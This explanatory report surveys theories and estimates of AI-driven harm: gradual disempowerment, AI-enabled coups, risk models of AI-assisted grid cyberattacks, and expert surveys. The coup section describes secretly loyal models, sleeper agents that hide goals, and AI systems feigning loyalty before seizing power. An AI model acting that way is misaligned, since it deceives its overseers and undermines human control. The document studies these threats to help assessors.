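Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments can also carry influence the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem from one institution to another. If a state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government instead of employers, while the government no longer depends on them. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax it proposes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The urgency makes sense, but the tax would itself move public revenue from wages to AI, so it would need to come with stronger political rights.

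Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more damaging criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. People have often fought technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

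The machine-breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to predict and suppress unrest, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, so resistance loses force as automation reduces that need. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while most employers still need most of their staff, and weaker for a later period when they don't.

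In Jedlička's alternative account, the gravest disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI before the technology arrives. People who depend on the AI industry for their income and people it has displaced form opposing political blocs, which come into open conflict. Whether the public believes AI caused a round of redundancies matters more than whether it did. For an assessor, this adds another way that job loss could damage democratic institutions, years before any government stopped needing its citizens.

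### AI-enabled coups

Power could also become concentrated much faster, and on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the same dependence on people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking would remove this protection in three ways.

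An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. A president who is commander-in-chief could reasonably ask that military robots obey presidential orders, and a war scare would discourage officials from objecting. If the president later ordered the robots to surround the parliament, there would be no soldiers to refuse. The army would not need to be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

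The head of an AI company might also tell its internal AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually into one that controlled an army's drones. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment. Davidson and colleagues concede that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that an executive could not yet build it into a leading model without colleagues noticing. They expect both obstacles to shrink once AI does the research and few human colleagues remain.

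Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human workers those systems might be equivalent to. In one forecast, the largest AI company has computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers. Even the lowest figure would exceed the staff of almost any government ministry.

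With such a workforce, a small group might hack an army's robots or secretly build its own. It might also use AI to make older ways of seizing or expanding power more effective. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and elected leaders have often dismantled the checks on their power from within. AI could help such leaders draft legal arguments, target propaganda and prosecute opponents selectively.

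The slower processes could make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues cite research that links social upheaval, which mass job loss might cause, to more coups. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments that depend on revenue from AI to become less accountable.

The best objection is that rivals would stop a takeover. If several companies and agencies had similarly capable AI systems, each could use its own to detect and block another's attempt. Davidson and colleagues accept that a takeover would be hard if everyone had these capabilities, and they consider the risk significantly higher with a single leading project. They reply that fewer projects may remain at the front, because training costs are rising, a government might merge projects for security reasons, and the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Even with several leading companies, a few executives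 might have access to systems that neither the public nor their own employees can use.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead can widen even when the leader and the follower are on the same growth path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. While output doubles every four years, the leader produces about 19% more than the follower (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Once output doubles every year, the leader produces twice as much. If growth were steadily exponential, the ratio between their outputs would not change. The danger of a widening lead therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate, which is forecast but not established.

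A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could succeed for a time with systems that only pretended to be loyal, until those systems took power for themselves.

### The objection from slow institutional change

Some researchers doubt that any of this could happen quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast and to transform society, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of that transformation. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still needs clinical trials that take years. Regulation, professional norms, habit and political opposition slow adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" covers inventions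 as important as electricity and the internet. They contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species.

The objection is strong for labour displacement. New kinds of work take time to appear, and a clerk can retire or retrain over fifteen years but not over two. If adoption is slow, the productivity and reinstatement effects have more time to offset displacement, even if the same number of tasks is eventually automated.

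It is less effective against gradual disempowerment, which already assumes slow change and requires no sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition gradually removes the obstacles, because organisations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Delay gives people time to strengthen institutions, but it helps only if they use it. Kapoor and colleagues largely agree. They call institutions an important source of stability but say these institutions need serious reforms, and they reject preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

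The argument that AI could enable a coup covers two cases. A plot that needs robot battalions might have to wait decades because armies buy equipment slowly and test it carefully, although Davidson and colleagues expect competition between militaries to shorten the wait. A chief executive who uses AI inside their own company doesn't need anyone else to adopt it. This second case depends on whether AI can run AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and a widening gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models, and a different result would weaken the objection to the second case.

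### When concentrated power becomes permanent

Concentrated power has often been dispersed again, as when governments broke up monopolies or dictatorships fell. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore distinguish between concentrating authority and making that concentration permanent. In their sequence, people first hand important decisions to AI systems or those who run them, and then lose meaningful control over their affairs. The loss becomes permanent only if every realistic way of restoring control also disappears. A country that lets AI manage its power stations has not reached that point as long as it can replace the system, overrule it or elect a government that will.

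An assessor can apply this test to each theory by asking which checks would remain afterwards. After a wave of redundancies, voters could still demand higher taxes on AI firms. Davidson and colleagues note that after a coup in one country, other states might prevent its rulers from keeping power indefinitely. But they add that treaties against interference could become permanent, and that a ruler who dominated the whole world would face no outside check. AI could also preserve a regime's goals after its founders died, removing the succession crises that have ended many dictatorships.

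Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. A large market share shows that one firm could do great damage, but not that competition authorities and courts can no longer act.

### Pathways, warning signs and probabilities

These theories can help a provider write the scenarios that the EU Code calls for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns the work of Kulveit and colleagues into a chain in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the risk management must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs, which is mostly beyond a developer's control.

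The choice of causal chain affects the choice of remedy. In this version, AI causes harm by reducing people's income, so a generous state payment to everyone would prevent it. In the original argument, AI also weakens governments' reasons to listen to citizens, and the same payment might make citizens more dependent on the state. A provider that wrote down only the shorter chain could recommend a remedy that addresses only part of the harm.

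The theories also indicate what to watch. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income and, separately, AI's share, as well as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become. The signs of a coup in the table come from the risk factors Davidson and colleagues describe. The last column lists findings that would make each outcome less likely.

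| Outcome | Warning signs | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting job loss | AI takes over new kinds of work almost as soon as they appear | People keep filling new kinds of jobs as AI spreads |
| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share falls; AI supplies a growing part of state revenue; officials rely on AI to write laws | Governments that live on AI revenue still respond to voters |
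| AI-enabled coup | One project is far ahead; executives use the strongest models without monitoring; military systems answer to one person | Several projects stay level; outside auditors can inspect models and training data |

Some signs that AI is displacing workers and concentrating power might appear in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people cede power to chatbots in real conversations, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose loan officers who accept an assistant's recommendations process three times as many applications as colleagues who assess them on their own. The bank promotes the faster officers, and its lending gradually comes to reflect the assistant's priorities, even though a person signs every decision. Job figures would look normal, so an assessor would have to compare the loans each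 group approves.

These theories don't yield a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control, but note that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people in a position to seize power would try. An assessor could still use the theories to split a pathway into steps, then multiply the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Those estimates would have to come from data or expert judgement, and disagreements about them compound quickly. Over five steps, an estimate of 90% for each gives 59% overall, while 50% for each gives 3%.

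## Quantitative models of infrastructure failure

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps works better for blackouts than for coups, because power companies keep records of outages, engineers know how a grid fails, and economists can estimate the cost of a day without electricity. Quantitative risk models use this knowledge to estimate how often a harm will occur, how much it will cost, and how much AI changes both.

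### How to build a risk model

A modeller first chooses a scenario narrow enough to estimate, such as hackers cutting off power to one region. The modeller then splits it into steps, commonly using an event tree, fault tree or Bayesian network, and estimates each step twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. Multiplying the estimates gives the expected harm in each case, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Each estimate has a range, so the final figure has one too, which shows how unsure the modeller is.

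An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches forward into possible outcomes. Suppose an attacker gets into a utility's office network. Security staff either notice or they don't, and if they don't, the attacker either reaches the control system or fails to. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR. For example, a hospital loses all power if the grid fails AND its generator fails. If these failures are independent, with a 1% chance for the grid and 5% for the generator, the hospital has a 0.05% chance of losing all power. If either of two independent faults, A or B, can stop the generator, its chance of failing is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The last term is subtracted because P(A) and P(B) both include the cases where the two faults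 occur together.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its influences, and modellers can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. A single variable, such as whether AI can write working attack code, can raise the chance of several steps at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, describes two drawbacks. The tables grow very quickly as influences are added (a variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows), and a standard network cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

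### A worked example

In this example, hackers attack a power utility that serves half a million people. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 40 | × 2 |
| Chance that an attempt reaches the control system | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Chance of a major outage after that | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Cost of an outage | $200 million | $250 million | × 1.25 |
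| **Expected outages a year** | 0.04 | 0.36 | × 9 |
| **Expected cost a year** | $8 million | $90 million | × 11.25 |

The utility can expect an outage every 25 years without AI and about every three years with it. No input more than triples, but the cost rises elevenfold because the increases multiply.

The chance of reaching the control system has the largest effect. Its rise from 2% to 6% accounts for 45% of the total increase on a logarithmic scale (ln 3 ÷ ln 11.25), which analysts use because the logarithms of multiplied inputs add up. The extra attempts account for 29%, the higher chance of an outage for 17% and the higher cost for 9%.

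The same input also contributes most to the uncertainty. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their "with AI" values.

| Input | Plausible range with AI | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 to 80 | $45 million to $180 million |
| Chance of reaching the control system | 1.5% to 24% | $23 million to $360 million |
| Chance of an outage after that | 5% to 45% | $30 million to $270 million |
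| Cost of an outage | $100 million to $625 million | $36 million to $225 million |

The utility would therefore learn most by measuring how often attackers using AI get through, for example with the simulated attacks described in the next section.

The yearly cost would be $1.5 million if all four inputs were at the bottom of their ranges and $5.4 billion if all were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs vary independently along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About 90% of the results then fall between $11 million and $740 million. The middle result is still $90 million, but a few disastrous results raise the average to about $200 million. A company that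 reported only the middle figure would understate its expected loss by more than half.

### When many utilities fail together

Society can usually cope with the failure of one utility, so the harm depends heavily on how many fail at once. Suppose a country has 100 utilities, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one fails each year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 100. The table compares this case with a country where every utility depends on the same component, such as one AI model, and fails only when that component does.

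| | Independent failures | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

In the country with the shared component, a failure is likely to do more than 100 times the damage of a single failure in the other country, because no neighbouring utility can send spare power or repair crews. The country with the shared component still looks safer in most years, and a regulator who looked only at the past decade would probably see no failures there and several in the other country.

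If the component caused only a tenth of each utility's risk, or 0.1% a year, the chance of ten or more failures would still be about 1 in 1,000, over 10,000 times the chance if failures were independent. For a national estimate, a modeller may therefore gain more from finding out what utilities have in common than from measuring each one's failure rate more precisely.

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied this kind of dependence, called algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring and lending. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own.

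Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Suppose an algorithm judges job applicants slightly better than either of two employers' own recruiters. Each employer gains by adopting it, but once both do, they make the same mistakes and lose the benefit of independent judgments. Their hires can then be worse overall than if both had kept using their recruiters. Utilities could end up in a similar position if they all bought the same forecasting model because it was the best available.

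How closely failures match also depends on what the organisations share. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems with common components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made their outcomes more alike, but sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it to each task. Two utilities that use the same AI model might therefore fail together less often than the table suggests, although an outage at the model's supplier would still affect both.

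Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture by a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. They doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. But their argument concerns decisions about individuals, and it is weaker for power grids, where failures do more damage when they happen at the same time.

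*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research showing that, for many tasks, several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. Where this holds for grid software, neighbouring utilities could use different models without losing accuracy.

### Published models of AI-enabled attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first systematic attempts to quantify the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. It models nine scenarios, from an amateur's fraudulent emails to espionage by a state. For each, it estimates the yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers without AI, it estimates a loss of about $102 million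 a year, based on 10 groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers linked each input to one of two benchmarks, or standard sets of hacking tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, then discussed and revised their answers. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts.

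In two of those eight scenarios, state-level hackers move from a power utility's office network into its control systems. In one, they attack a regional utility with about 500,000 customers and cut off tens of thousands of them for hours or days. In the other, they attack a utility with 7 to 9 million customers and disable about 30 substations at once, leaving around a million customers without power. The simulated experts judged that the AI of late 2025 could not yet help much with the sophisticated break-ins needed against the larger utility, but that an AI that solved every benchmark task probably could. With such an AI, they expected attackers to shift towards large utilities, but they expected successful attacks to rise less for large utilities than for small ones.

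There are good reasons to distrust these estimates. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. Their ranges were also wide, with a 90% range of about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for ransomware attacks with late-2025 AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They did not account for any improvement in defences, which probably biases the estimates upwards. Attackers' tools have also improved greatly since 2025, which biases the estimates downwards.

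*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers attacks that exploit a shared component. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so a single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations at once. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, in 2017, the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. Their risk model combines attackers' ability to build a destructive worm, their willingness to release it, and the likely damage.

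Halstead and Righetti also surveyed small groups of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With this AI ability |
|---|---|---|
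| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same chance, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same damage, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The researchers found the figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. They put more weight on their other estimates, including the risk model, in which the AI ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage from the first major worm. The median expert expected AI to reach this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because AI progressed rapidly in 2026.

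GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a single attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. Such a blackout would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and a single new AI ability would probably not remove it. The study suggests that companies may do better to set their warning thresholds around $10 billion attacks, which appear much easier to carry out.

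In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, researchers including Jackson and Raman (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set such thresholds. Unlike Murray and colleagues, they include defences as variables in the network. A company could then estimate the chance of crossing a set level of harm and how much a proposed safeguard would reduce that chance.

### Insurers' loss scenarios

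Insurers usually start with a hypothetical disaster and estimate its cost. In 2015, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack that blacked out 15 US states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports economic losses of up to $1 trillion and possible insurance claims of more than $70 billion. The top estimate is ten times GovAI's figure for a blackout of similar size, probably because of differences in how long the power stays off and which indirect losses the researchers count. Damage estimates can therefore be very uncertain even when the event is clearly defined.

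Lloyd's and Cambridge later modelled an attack on a major payment system. Lloyd's put the worldwide loss at $3.5 trillion, based on the effect on gross domestic product in 107 countries. Infosecurity Magazine reports a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years, depending on severity. The United States would lose the most, at $1.1 trillion, according to Carrier Management (2023), and insurance would cover only a small part of the total. Customers worldwide paid about $9.2 billion for cyber insurance in 2022.

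The researchers gave the attack a yearly likelihood of about 3.3%, or once in 30 years, according to The Record. Multiplying this by $3.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $117 billion a year. That result depends on the 3.3% estimate, which has far less evidence behind it than the cost of a payment failure. An assessor would also have to estimate how much AI raises the likelihood, as in the utility example.

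### Do these methods suit general-purpose AI?

Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models work in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, whereas nobody can list every way a general-purpose AI system might fail in the open-ended settings where people use it. Several people who make this criticism, including Murray, build such models themselves.

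A model leaves out every scenario that nobody thought of, so its estimate of total risk is too low. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current models give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a utility choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that a product is safe enough to release. All the published models described here cover only deliberate attacks, so they also leave out accidents in which a shared AI model gives many utilities the same bad instruction.

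Most models also treat their inputs as independent. If an attack takes three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the same AI skill decides all three steps, they succeed or fail together, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for each step's chance of success given the AI's benchmark score and success in the previous step. Modelling every connection is difficult, however, because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

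The modellers reply that nuclear safety also began with flawed estimates. As *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975 and partly rejected the findings in 1979. But engineers had to write down their assumptions for the study, so critics could then correct them. The study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station began with events of this kind.

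This is a good reason to build the models, but a weaker reason to trust their totals. Engineers could check predictions about pumps and valves against years of maintenance records. The SaferAI team has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and attackers change their methods when defences improve. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, such as by running trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. They also recommend comparing several models, since models that give different damage estimates may still show that the same safeguard reduces damage most.

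A reader of the SaferAI summary asked whether experts would give better answers if researchers asked them directly for the total damage. For example, the number of attacks might jump once an attack became profitable, and multiplying separate estimates would miss this. The worm study gives some reason to doubt that direct questions work better, since its researchers found the totals they produced implausible. Asking both ways at least shows where the direct and multiplied totals conflict.

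Some decisions do not need a precise probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, recommends combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable. For example, a power grid regulator could limit how many utilities depend on one AI model. In the earlier example, a limit of nine would prevent that model from causing ten failures at once, whatever its chance of failing.

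## Surveys of experts and the public

The researchers who modelled cyberattacks asked experts to fill gaps in their data. No outage records or insurance claims exist for concentrated power and weakened democracies, so researchers have asked experts to judge these harms as a whole. Others have run forecasting panels or surveyed the public.

### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the written reasons, and panellists may revise their answers. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of a serious blackout at 2% and another puts it at 40%. The written reasons might show that the second was counting every outage longer than an hour. Once both use the same definition, the answers might be 2% and 10%, with the remaining gap reflecting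 a disagreement about how well utilities defend themselves.

Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the group by reputation, but the majority can still influence panellists because they see the group's answers before they revise their own. Their answers can therefore converge without becoming more accurate.

### The 2026 study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. To qualify, panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

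Panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field over the five years to September 2030. Giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant assigning it a 15% probability. They assessed each risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new safeguards for AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

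| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Over 10% | 11% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. The order of the risks is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%). "False information" means errors that AI spreads unintentionally, while deliberate political disinformation was a separate risk.

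Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one panellist may have imagined a licensing law and another a few voluntary tests. The lower figures also apply only if governments and companies act. If an assessor put the chance of that at 50%, the panel's means would imply 14.5% for power centralisation, halfway between 18% and 11%.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel judged AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It gave most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers face the danger but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Airlines and aircraft makers work under binding standards and legal liability, but AI has few equivalents yet.

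Panellists disagreed about who should deal with job loss. One argued that chatbot makers owe call-centre workers no more than makers of solar cells owe coal miners, because the employer decides whom to replace. On that view, a developer could list lost call-centre jobs among its risks and leave its customers to deal with them. Better data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a company owes to people outside it.

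In the study summarized in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. The ratings give little information about electricity or water, because the definitions accompanying the summary put utilities in the same category as shops, warehouses and transport companies.

### What counted as a catastrophe

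Panellists used a scale with ten kinds of harm. The table shows the four most relevant.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief local disruption | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
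| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Hospitals unable to function | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told panellists to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A loss of $100 billion therefore counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Putting that sum on the same level as a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas US regulators value a life at millions of dollars when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

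Job loss can reach the financial threshold fairly easily. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for most people. Another argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion over the five years. An expert who counts accumulated losses like these may consider a catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagines a single deadly attack may put the chance at 1%, and the published mean combines both kinds of answer.

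Power centralisation has a similar problem. One panellist based part of an estimate on the money that investors and creditors would lose if dominant AI companies squeezed out start-ups. That is a real cost, but it is very different from a coup or a government that no longer needs its citizens, so the 18% can't be used as the probability of either.

The threshold for "catastrophic" harm to democracy is much stricter. An authoritarian takeover of one country counts only as "severe", the same level as a $100 million loss. An expert who expected AI to help end democracy in France but nowhere else would have had no reason to assign points to "catastrophic" for that harm.

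### How far to trust the averages

A mean can also hide deep disagreement. If 80 experts give a 2.5% chance and 20 give 80%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is 18%, which is far from every expert's estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as power centralisation.

People who specialise in a risk may also be more worried about it. Some panellists nominated themselves, and each rated only the fields in which they claimed expertise. The specialists on cyberattacks and on inequality were partly different people, so a gap of a few points between the two risks could come from who rated them. The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as measured frequencies, but they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable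 under many risk-management frameworks, including those for dams. That comparison is fair only if the 10% is roughly accurate, and experts on AI have far fewer past failures on which to base an estimate than dam engineers do.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The study did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%.

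The 85% figure is probably too high, even if every individual estimate is right, because the risks are connected. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one event would count twice. Competition between developers could also make several risks worse at once.

The independent calculation is also very sensitive to shared errors of judgement. If the true chance of each catastrophe were 1%, it would give about 17%. A panel that is too pessimistic about every risk will also be too pessimistic about the total, and adding more risks to the list will not cancel out the error.

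### A European panel on democracy

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements about policy. In the first round, 55% of panellists named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% named disinformation, 41% algorithmic discrimination and 32% economic disruption.

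Only 22 people answered the first round, two of whom worked in industry. The 55% figure therefore represents 12 people, two more than the number who named disinformation. The organisers published the study in December 2025, but the panellists had answered in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. The panellists also did not see the full first-round results before the second round, so the study lacks some of the feedback that makes a Delphi study useful.

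When all 272 experts on Saeri's panel chose up to three top concerns from the 24 risks, 23.5% picked power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This share is lower than the European panel's partly because the list was much longer. The two panels agree that the issue is important, but neither percentage is a probability that power will become concentrated.

Ojanen and colleagues also asked panellists separately what they wanted and what they expected. Some 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. An estimate of future harm should not assume that a safeguard will exist just because experts favour it.

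### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These figures are far below the Delphi panel's 21%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly. One tournament used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, while the panel's was 1 million deaths or $100 billion.

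A newer panel gave similarly low estimates for an event of that size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and their median estimates depended heavily on how quickly AI improves up to 2030.

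| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

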